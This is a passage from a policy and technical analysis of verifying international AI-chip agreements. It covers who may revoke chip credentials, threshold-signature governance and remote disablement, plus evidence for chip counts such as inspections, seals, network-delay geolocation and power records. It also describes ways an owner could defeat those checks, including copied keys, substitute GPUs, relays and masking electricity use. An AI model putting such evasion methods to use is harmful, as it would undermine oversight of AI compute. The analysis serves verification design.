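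Petrie and Aarne want outsiders to be able to confirm that such a system has no hidden means of control. An audit could find a secret off switch, but it couldn't stop the licence issuer from openly refusing renewals during a political dispute. A state would have good reason to reject licences if a rival could decide alone whether to renew them.

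## Who may revoke a chip's credentials under an international agreement?

Revoking a certificate makes verifiers stop trusting the chip, while refusing to renew a licence makes the chip stop working. People call both "revocation", and sometimes use the word for deleting a chip from the register. An agreement would have to assign four separate powers, which different parties hold today.

| Power | Effect | Who holds it today |
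|---|---|---|
| Declare a key compromised | verifiers stop accepting its signatures | the manufacturer, though each verifier decides whether to follow |
| Remove a chip from the register | the count falls by one | nobody internationally; manufacturers, owners and some governments keep their own records |
| Issue a replacement credential | the chip can prove its identity again | the manufacturer, if the hardware allows it |
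| Stop the chip from working | the owner loses its computing power | whoever controls the building; nobody remotely, according to Nvidia |

If someone copies a chip's key, the chip still exists, so deleting its entry would leave a working accelerator unregistered. An inspectorate should delete an entry only when it knows what happened to the chip. Aarne and Petrie suggest sending failed devices to a trusted facility that destroys them. *Memo*, the early flexHEG proposal, would do without registers because each chip would enforce the rules itself, so the most important power would belong to whoever signs the chips' firmware.

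Nvidia denies having the fourth power, the ability to switch chips off remotely. "There is no kill switch", it said in a statement quoted by Wccftech. Tom's Hardware notes that even if Nvidia's fleet software showed that GPUs had been smuggled to China, the company could not switch them off. This limit applies to current products and need not be permanent. CNAS suggested in 2024 that firmware updates could add an early form of operating licence to exported chips, and Nvidia signs the firmware for its GPUs.

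### Candidates and precedents

Nvidia is well placed to declare an Nvidia key compromised, since it has the factory records and already runs the revocation service, but it also has a reason to avoid doing so. Every revocation harms a customer, and Nvidia might have to supply a replacement. AMD saw no need for action after BadFuse, and Google may delay revoking a batch key that many phones share. A manufacturer also has to obey its home government, so a rival state would probably treat the manufacturer and that government as one party.

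The US government could decide for itself when to revoke a chip's credentials. The Commerce Department already has broad authority over chip exports, and Nvidia's new tracking requirement is meant to support the department's audits. But under a treaty, the United States would be judging its rivals' accelerators as well as its own. Domestic politics could also change US policy. The Standard describes a bill, the AI Overwatch Act, that would give Congress a larger role in reviewing export rules.

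The state where a chip is located can send police to the data centre, and would probably claim the decision to revoke as a matter of sovereignty. Electronic passports work on a similar principle, in that each state uses its own keys to sign the data in its passports. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, runs a directory where states publish their certificates and revocation lists, so that border officers elsewhere can check a passport. The directory shows that states can share revocation data without giving up control of their keys. However, a state has good reason to report a stolen passport key because it wants its passports to be hard to forge, whereas a state hiding accelerators would want the copied keys to remain valid.

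Other states would not have to accept those keys, because a verifier can always reject a signature. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites, and made more than 500 false ones. Someone used a false Google certificate to spy on people in Iran. DigiNotar had discovered the break-in weeks earlier but hadn't told the public or the browser makers. After the false Google certificate was discovered, the browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted issuers.

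This also cut off honest customers, including Dutch government websites. Mozilla at first made an exception for the government's certificates, then withdrew it within days. Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands at the government's request, to give websites time to replace their certificates. DigiNotar went bankrupt that September.

Verifiers can stop trusting an issuer without its agreement. On the web, though, this meant that for a short time, whether a site's certificate worked depended on the visitor's browser and country. If each party to a treaty kept its own list of trusted keys, the parties might publish different counts of the same accelerators. Each party could keep the right to distrust a signature, but the official count would need one agreed list.

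An international inspectorate could maintain that list. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a larger role for an international authority, which would license AI chips for listed countries under export controls. According to the paper, such agreements appear hard to protect against a member that later decides to break them.

An inspectorate would also have to rely on equipment that belongs to the state it is inspecting. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has this problem when it shares cameras or detectors with a nuclear plant's operator or another inspectorate. Its rules for joint use require that it can still reach independent conclusions, so it must be able to confirm that the data came from the right instrument and that nobody altered them. The host wants to know that the equipment is safe and doesn't reveal secrets. An accelerator's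 host and the inspectorate should likewise both be able to check the evidence for a revocation.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has no equivalent of the power to disable chips. If a state violates its safeguards obligations, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council, but the agency can't shut down the state's reactors.

Aarne and Petrie consider a device with two security processors, one from each of two rival blocs, that would lock down if the processors' outputs didn't match. This would stop either bloc from using a back door in its own processor to approve a forbidden computation, but either could still shut down the device by making its processor give a wrong answer. Aarne and Petrie see a similar danger in letting one bloc alone design the security processor for the other's chips, because a deliberate flaw in the licence mechanism might let that bloc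 restrict the chips.

### Three signatures out of five

Several parties can control a revocation jointly through a threshold signature, which requires $k$ of $n$ parties to take part. Suppose five parties want any three of them to be able to sign. They choose a secret signing key $s$ and two random numbers $a$ and $b$, which define a curve:

$$f(x) = s + ax + bx^2$$

Party 1 receives $f(1)$, party 2 receives $f(2)$, and so on. Three points determine the curve, and therefore $s$, but two points leave $s$ unknown because, for every possible value of $s$, a curve of this kind passes through both.

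For example, if $s = 7$, $a = 3$ and $b = 2$, the five shares are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. The first three parties could recover the key as

$$3 \times 12 - 3 \times 21 + 34 = 7$$

Real systems use enormous numbers and do the arithmetic modulo a prime. They also avoid ever putting the key together. In one common scheme, a signature is $sM$, where $M$ is a point on an elliptic curve that depends on the message. Each party publishes its share times $M$, and anyone can combine three of these partial signatures in the same way:

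$$3f(1)M - 3f(2)M + f(3)M = sM$$

Nobody can feasibly work out a share from a partial signature. The parties can also generate the shares jointly, so no one ever knows $s$.

Any three of the five parties can force a revocation. Blocking a revocation also takes three, because if only two refuse, the other three can still sign. In general, if $k$ of $n$ parties must sign, it takes at least $n - k + 1$ parties to block. Aarne and Petrie give the number as $n - k$, which is one too few.

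| Signatures required, out of five | Smallest group that can sign | Smallest group that can block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

With expiring licences, a chip keeps running only if enough parties sign its renewal, so parties can stop it by refusing to sign. Under a five-of-five rule, any one state could shut down everyone's accelerators this way, while under a one-of-five rule all five would have to refuse.

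Aarne and Petrie suggest letting any one of several signatories license a chip, as a protection against abuse. Elsewhere they propose denying licences to chips that a government claims to have lost, to reassure others that it isn't secretly using them. These two ideas conflict if that government is one of the signatories, because it could license its own missing chips. If a licence required two signatures, the government would need another signatory's help.

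Aarne and Petrie prefer that changes to the chips' rules require unanimity among a small group of major states or blocs, with smaller states sharing one vote. Each update would expire, perhaps after three months, and a majority could extend the current version if the group couldn't agree on a new one. Without this extension, a state that had found a way around the restrictions on its own chips could disable everyone else's by refusing to sign updates.

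If extending the old version required a majority of three parties, any two could refuse an extension and make demands of the third. If a single signature were enough, a state could publicly approve a stricter update and secretly extend the old rules for some of its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each party's signing key in secure hardware that numbers everything it signs, so it can't produce two conflicting approvals.

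A treaty should also record who voted to revoke a key. In the scheme above, the signature is the same no matter which three parties made it. The chips or verifiers could instead store all five public keys and count separate signatures, which takes more space but shows who signed.

Joint control reassures only the states that share it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that a group of chip-producing states could require features such as remote enforcement and multisignature control over starting a frontier training run. A country outside that group might be little more reassured by five allies holding the keys than by one ally holding them.

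### Locating chips and switching them off

China has already objected to remote control of chips, although no law yet requires it. In 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. According to Fortune (2025), the regulator cited US lawmakers' call for tracking and a claim by unnamed American AI experts that Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips.

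The regulator has questioned location checks too, even though Nvidia planned its own as optional software that customers would install themselves. TRT World reports that Beijing asked whether such features could give the United States access to secure systems. Nvidia firmly denies that they could.

The dispute widened in November 2026, when the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips through other countries. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* quotes the foreign ministry calling this "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that one state applies its laws in another's territory. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures to protect China's sovereignty, shortly before the two governments were due to hold their first AI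 dialogue. Those complaints were about sales and rentals, and an American power to switch off chips in Malaysia would presumably provoke stronger ones.

US bills have so far not mandated kill switches. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the draft Chip Security Act would require location checks but not kill switches. The draft also prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process, and leaves more invasive enforcement, such as slowing chips down, for later study.

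Representative Bill Foster told Reuters in 2025 that he planned a bill to track chips and to stop unlicensed chips from starting. The Chip Security Act covers the tracking. Infobae reports that Foster now intends to propose compulsory operating licences in 2027.

Accounts of this plan differ on when a chip would need a licence. Infobae says each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting, while Ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?* ("What isn't Nvidia telling?") says the chip would need a valid licence to run at all. If the check happens only on connection, an owner might be able to keep using a smuggled chip offline. Either way, if only US regulators could issue the licences, the United States would have the fourth power over licensed chips in every other country.

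Aarne and Petrie argue for multilateral control, under which several states must sign each change. No state could then use the mechanism to pursue its own political aims, or suddenly abandon the rules by rewriting them alone. States that are falling behind in AI would keep some say over how others use it. Aarne and Petrie even consider letting each bloc disable much of the others' AI computing, mainly as leverage in negotiations.

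Still, they think an agreement that only verifies compliance would probably be more stable than one in which the chips enforce the rules. If one side cheated, the other could respond immediately, without first finding a way around the restrictions on its own chips. This is a good argument for leaving remote disablement out of a first treaty.

### What the treaty would have to specify

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides an AI agreement into rules, institutions and technical mechanisms, and assesses only whether the mechanisms are technically feasible. Most of the difficulties with revocation involve the rules and institutions. The following terms illustrate one way a five-party agreement could settle who may revoke a chip's credentials.

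| Decision | Evidence needed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Mark a chip as unconfirmed | reasonable suspicion | any one party, for 14 days; then three of five |
| Revoke its key | strong evidence that someone outside the chip has the key | three of five |
| Issue a new key | an inspector's record of the re-keying | the manufacturer and the inspectorate together |
| Delete it from the register | evidence of the chip's destruction or lawful removal | three of five |
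| Stop it from working | evidence of a serious violation, after an appeal | four of five |

If the last decision worked through expiring licences, any two signatures would have to be enough to renew a licence. A state hiding accelerators would then need only one ally to keep them licensed. Requiring fewer signatures to stop a chip would make this harder, but would also make it easier to stop an innocent state's chips.

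A correct signature on a new message shows that someone has the chip's key, but not that anyone attacked the chip. If the manufacturer keeps copies of its chips' root secrets, its home government could use them to fake proof that a rival's keys were stolen. The treaty should therefore also require evidence of how the key leaked, which is easier to judge if the manufacturer keeps no copies.

Evidence that a chip's key was stolen is enough to revoke the key but not to punish the chip's present owner, because it doesn't identify the thief, who may be a previous owner.

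**Notice of revocation.** Advance notice would give a guilty owner time to return the missing chips or invent an explanation for their absence. But without any notice, an honest owner might learn of the revocation from a customer whose checks had started to fail. The inspectorate could notify both the host state and the owner when its inspectors arrive.

A party that learns of a theft in progress may not have time to gather three signatures, so the example lets it mark chips as unconfirmed on its own. The mark lapses after two weeks, and the treaty should stop a party from repeatedly renewing it on the same evidence. No party should be able to stop chips on its own, even in an emergency.

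Owners should be able to appeal a revocation, because mistakes are likely, as Intel's faulty reference data and the failed checks after Hopper memory repairs showed. People who didn't make the original decision should test the accelerator in a machine that both sides trust. Until that test is done, the chip would stay in the register as unconfirmed.

The treaty should set the deadline for re-keying by the number of servers, and pause it while the owner waits for the manufacturer or an inspector. Suppose the suspect batch of 10,000 accelerators from the earlier example can accept new keys. They fill 1,250 servers, which the 50 teams assumed earlier could re-key in 13 working days. The work would take 100 working days if each accelerator were in a separate server.

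**Liability.** If those accelerators can't accept new keys, replacing them costs $300 million. The owner should pay if it copied the keys, and the manufacturer should pay if its design was at fault, but it may be impossible to tell which happened. A 1% levy on the example fleet's $3 billion purchase price would raise $30 million, a tenth of the replacement cost. A party that accuses others without good evidence should also pay part of the cost, because otherwise it could damage a rival at little expense to itself.

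The signing arrangements must still work after a party withdraws from the agreement. Aarne and Petrie would put the approving states' public keys into each device during assembly and require all of those states to sign rule changes. A state that left might then have to sign its own removal, so the treaty and the firmware would need a procedure for removing a party without its signature. With threshold signatures, the remaining parties can create new shares for the same key, but they must also destroy their old ones. Otherwise, a departing state that obtained two old shares could combine them with its own and sign alone.

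If chips needed licences that expire, a state that withdrew from the agreement would lose the use of its chips once the remaining parties refused to renew them. Aarne and Petrie suggest a fallback that always allows small-scale computing. That would protect ordinary users, but a major state would probably not accept it as a substitute for its frontier data centres.

They also use a simple model of two rival blocs to ask when leaving would pay. Staying in the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc, winning an AI race is worth $w$, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If $p$ is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and $q$ is the chance that the first bloc to leave wins, then staying is better as long as

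$$w(1-p)q < 1$$

With $w = 1.5$ and $p = 0.1$, this holds if $q is below 0.74$. If $w$ is 2 instead, $q$ has to be below 0.56. These numbers are guesses, but a bloc that could switch off the other's accelerators as it left would have a higher $q$, and so more reason to leave.

A manufacturer may want to hide the theft of its certificate-authority key, as DigiNotar hid its break-in. The treaty should require the manufacturer to report a suspected theft within days, and should let three of the five parties, without the manufacturer's consent, stop accepting new certificates. The inspectorate could rely on its own record of factory public keys while the manufacturer sets up a new certificate authority.

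The manufacturer may also go out of business, as the certificate authority DigiNotar did within weeks of its breach becoming public. Someone else must then be able to certify the chips' existing public keys. The parties to the agreement could do this with a jointly held signing key, provided they set it up in advance and every verifier already has the matching public key.

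## What can support a count when chip keys are in doubt?

While the parties to an agreement argue over a revocation or wait for new keys, an inspectorate can send people to look at the chips. It can also use evidence from data-centre operators, factories, network delays and electricity meters. These methods don't depend entirely on the chips' secret keys, but each requires the inspectorate to trust somebody.

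### Checking 150 chips

In the running example, 2,000 of 100,000 registered accelerators are missing from their declared sites. An inspector who picks one entry at random and looks for the chip has a 98% chance of finding it there. The chance that 150 such checks turn up at least one missing chip is

$$1 - 0.98^{150} \approx 95\%$$

The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the fleet. If 2% are missing, 150 checks give about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, even in a fleet of a million. The same chance takes about 300 checks if 1% are missing and about 3,000 if 0.1% are.

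If all 150 chips are present, the inspectorate can be 95% confident that fewer than about 2% are missing. If three are absent, its best estimate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 6%, or 400 to 6,000 chips. That would justify a fuller search, but it wouldn't establish the correct total.

The calculation assumes that the inspectorate chooses the chips and that the owner can't bring a missing one back before inspectors check for it. An owner with several sites could also move the same chips from site to site ahead of the inspectors, who would have to visit every site at once or mark the chips they had seen.

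The chips should also come from different servers. If the owner emptied whole servers, 2% of servers are affected, and opening 19 servers with eight accelerators each would supply 152 chips but have only a 32% chance of including an affected server.

Inspectors must also be able to tell a real chip from a substitute. An owner could leave an old, cheap GPU under the right heatsink while a server nearby answers with the copied key. If inspectors recognise only half of the substitutes, 150 checks have a 78% chance of finding one, and if they recognise none, the checks won't find any.

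Inspectors should therefore put each accelerator in their own test machine, as they would for re-keying, and run a demanding calculation on it. If the original had been swapped for another genuine accelerator of the same model, perhaps an unregistered one, the replacement would still pass. The GPU fingerprints that Tee and Happel tested could expose the swap if someone had recorded the original chip's fingerprint before sale. Their test is slow, but that wouldn't matter to an inspector standing beside the machine.

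Opening 150 servers would cost about $130,000, plus travel, at the staffing and downtime costs assumed earlier for re-keying. The inspectorate has to trust its own inspectors and test machines. It won't find unregistered chips this way, because it picks the sample from the register.

### Seals and cameras

A seal on a server shows whether anyone has opened it since the inspector left, so it can show that a chip stayed inside even if someone had already copied the chip's key. If an inspector tests an accelerator in June and finds the seal intact in September, the accelerator was inside that server all summer, provided the owner can't forge or bypass the seal. Seals are harder to forge if each has a random pattern, such as scattered glitter, that the inspector photographs.

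The main difficulty with seals is that hardware in a large cluster fails often, so technicians would routinely break them to make repairs. A camera could show whether a technician replaced one accelerator or carried off all eight, but not which chip was in the box. Operators would probably also object to filming near their customers' equipment.

Electronic seals and cameras usually sign their reports with secret keys, which could also be stolen because the owner has the devices on the premises all year. But an owner who has compromised the accelerator's key would still have to compromise a second device, which should preferably come from a different manufacturer.

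### Asking the operator of the building

After researchers extracted Intel's attestation keys by attaching cheap boards to the memory bus, users of Intel's trusted execution environments wanted evidence that a server was in a guarded data centre. Several schemes now try to provide that evidence by linking a processor to a known operator.

Intel's scheme, the Platform Ownership Endorsement, is a signed statement that a particular Intel server belongs to a named owner (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*). Every server has an identifier that appears in its attestations. The statement pairs this identifier with the owner's name, and its signer can be the owner, a cloud company or a fleet manager. A verifier who receives an attestation looks for a statement with the same identifier and checks who signed it. Intel doesn't sign these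 statements, and verifiers have to decide for themselves which signers to trust.

The scheme has no way to revoke an individual statement before it expires, and Intel's tool sets a default lifetime of five years. If the server changes owners, Bronk and colleagues recommend a factory reset, which gives it a new identifier that the old statement doesn't match. An owner who was secretly moving the server abroad would skip the reset. An inspectorate could address this by signing the statements itself, since the signer needn't be the owner, and setting each one to expire at the next visit.

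The statement only helps a verifier reject servers that no trusted operator vouches for. It doesn't help against a thief who already has the endorsed server's certification key, because the thief can include the right identifier in a forged attestation.

Google has a simpler arrangement for its own cloud. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* explains that a customer can take another identifier from the server's certificate and look it up in a public registry. The registry shows the server's zone and when Google last provisioned the server's attestation certificates. Flashbots has added the lookup to its verification software because the lookup already works, but it prefers Intel's scheme, which any hosting company could adopt.

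Proof of Cloud is meant for cases where the operator can't or won't sign anything. The Proof of Cloud Alliance maintains a database of hardware in legitimate clouds. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, human witnesses confirm that a provider controls particular hardware. The post describes this as hard to scale because someone has to verify each CPU. Of these schemes, Proof of Cloud is the closest to what an inspectorate would do.

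*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cryptographic version called data center execution assurance. A server's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), with a certificate from the cloud company, produces a second report alongside the TEE's attestation. Both reports contain measurements of the software that started the virtual machine, and the verifier checks that the measurements match. This is meant to stop an operator from combining an attestation from one machine with a TPM report from another. The researchers built it on Intel servers in Google's cloud. AMD's SEV-SNP doesn't yet record enough measurements after startup for the method to work.

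Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party" with a reputation to lose. That assumption fails when the AI developer owns the building, or when a state that wants to hide chips can give the operator orders.

By late 2026, only some of this was in use. Google's lookup worked, but Intel's scheme was still a draft standard, dated July 2026, with open-source tools. Benny_Intel wrote in *Platform Ownership Endorsements* that the first version of Intel's generator could only extract identifiers. By July, Intel's tools could also sign and check statements, but no hosting company seems to have announced that it issues them. Proof of Cloud had human witnesses, while its planned cryptographic checks and continuous monitoring had not started when the Ritual employee wrote.

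All these schemes vouch for a CPU. An owner could remove the eight accelerators from an endorsed server without affecting its endorsement.

### Measuring distance without Nvidia's key

Alpay and Alpay, who used memory timings to identify a GPU's model, also tested how well network delays could locate rented GPUs that offer no attestation. In one test, a GPU's server measured delays to 30 points with known locations. The tightest result put the server within 3,168 kilometres of one of them. That ruled out nine false locations, including New York and Mumbai, but couldn't distinguish the claimed site in Sofia from Reykjavik.

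Measuring in the other direction worked much better. For a B200, 169 probes on RIPE Atlas, a public measurement network, timed their connections to the server. The nearest one took 0.79 milliseconds. If signals travel at two-thirds of the speed of light, as they do in ordinary fibre, the server was at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.00079 \times 200{,}000 = 79 \text{ km}$$

away. Together, the probes placed it within 44 kilometres of the claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations. A V100 with no probe so close came out within 270 kilometres of its declared site. An owner with a faster link, such as microwave, could beat the fibre speed. At the full speed of light, the limit for the B200 would be 118 kilometres.

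The host can add a delay, so a slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away.

The probes must also be trustworthy. One of the 169 reported an impossibly short delay, apparently because its registered location was wrong, and Alpay and Alpay discarded it because it disagreed with the others. Discarding outliers would be risky if an adversary ran enough probes to outnumber the accurate ones, so an inspectorate should run its own. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Renting Google servers, as in the demonstration on H100s, would be cheaper but would mean trusting Google.

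Alpay and Alpay combine the delays with a GPU fingerprint in what they call a topology certificate. The customer runs a timing program on the GPU and reduces the results to a short summary. The certificate contains the network measurements and hashes of the summary, the program and its settings. Anyone can check the certificate without a GPU.

They argue that the fingerprint prevents an owner from forwarding challenges to a different GPU at the permitted site, because that GPU would have different timings. But in their tests, the replies that established the location came from a network port, while a full set of timings from a B200 took about 2.5 seconds. An owner could therefore answer the quick probes from an ordinary server at the declared site while running the fingerprint on the real GPU in another country.

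The hashes also show only that the data has not changed since the certificate was made. Alpay and Alpay assume that the customer runs the program and the provider may be dishonest. An inspectorate would likewise have to run the program itself, because an owner could submit invented timings with valid hashes. The method is better suited to spot checks on rented GPUs than to a census.

### Factory records, electricity and cables

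Production records can reveal chips that never entered the register. Suppose factories made 115,000 accelerators of the relevant types, of which 6,000 are in warehouses and inspectors have seen 4,000 destroyed. That leaves 105,000. If the register lists 100,000, then 5,000 are unaccounted for:

$$115{,}000 - 6{,}000 - 4{,}000 - 100{,}000 = 5{,}000$$

The 2,000 chips whose keys the owner copied wouldn't show up in this sum, because they are still in the register. A 1% error in the production figure would also change the result by 1,150 chips, and the share of chips that factories discard varies.

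Records of production volumes and customers cost little to collect, but manufacturers regard them as trade secrets. The inspectorate would also have to trust the manufacturer not to leave out a secret batch. It could check the production figures against suppliers' figures for memory stacks, since each accelerator model needs a fixed number of stacks and they usually come from another company. Shipping and customs records would help to show where the chips went.

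Electricity use is a rougher guide. At 1,200 watts each, 2,000 B200s use up to 2.4 megawatts. In a fleet of 100,000, their absence would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation in electricity use. But if one owner had declared 10,000 accelerators and removed 2,000, the site's maximum draw would fall by about a fifth. The owner could explain the drop by saying that the missing accelerators were idle, or hide it by running electric heaters.

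Power is more useful as an upper limit on the count. A site with a 12-megawatt supply can't run more than 10,000 B200s at full power, and in practice it can run fewer because cooling and other equipment also need electricity. Meters can also help find hidden chips. The 7,000 accelerators outside the declared sites in the example would need at least 8.4 megawatts at full power. That load would be hard to conceal in an empty warehouse, but an operator could easily spread it across several ordinary data centres.

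In large training clusters, each accelerator usually has its own fast network connection. Inspectors could compare the number of active ports with the number of declared accelerators, although an owner could plug other equipment into the ports. Network capacity between buildings also matters, because accelerators spread over several sites with slow links are much less useful for a single training run. A site with far more internal network capacity than its declared chips need is worth visiting.

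### Who could falsify several sources at once?

Suppose three checks each have a 20% chance of missing a violation. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is $0.2^3$, or 0.8%. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the owner has found a way to falsify all of them together. The chance of missing the violation becomes

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2^3 \approx 11\%$$

A fourth check that the owner could falsify in the same way would only reduce this to about 10%. The inspectorate would gain much more from a check that someone else controls.

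| Evidence | What it can support | Main cost | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random inspection | registered chips are on site that day | staff and travel | a corrupt inspector, or an owner with convincing substitutes |
| Seals and cameras | chips stayed there between visits | checks after repairs | an owner who can forge a seal or steal a camera's key |
| Endorsement of place | an operator vouches for the CPU | little per server | the operator |
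| Distance checks | something near the site can answer | trusted servers nearby | an owner with a copied key or a relay; whoever runs the servers |
| Production and sales records | the number of chips outside the register | access to trade secrets | the manufacturer or its government |
| Power and network use | how many chips a site could run | meters and analysis | the site's operator, perhaps with the power company |

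An owner who runs its own data centre could sign a false endorsement, answer pings with copied keys and run heaters to keep up electricity consumption. All three sources would then agree, but they would be little better evidence than the owner's own statement. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence would add little where it relies on software on the owner's server.

The host state could also give orders to the power company and customs. It would have more trouble altering a foreign factory's records or controlling inspectors who choose their own samples. The manufacturer's home state, however, might be able to obtain both the production records and the chips' root secrets.

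A state that makes its own accelerators and runs them in its own data centres could falsify the production records, the keys and the electricity bills together. The inspectorate would then have to rely mainly on its own visits and equipment, and on any information from foreign suppliers of memory or chipmaking tools.
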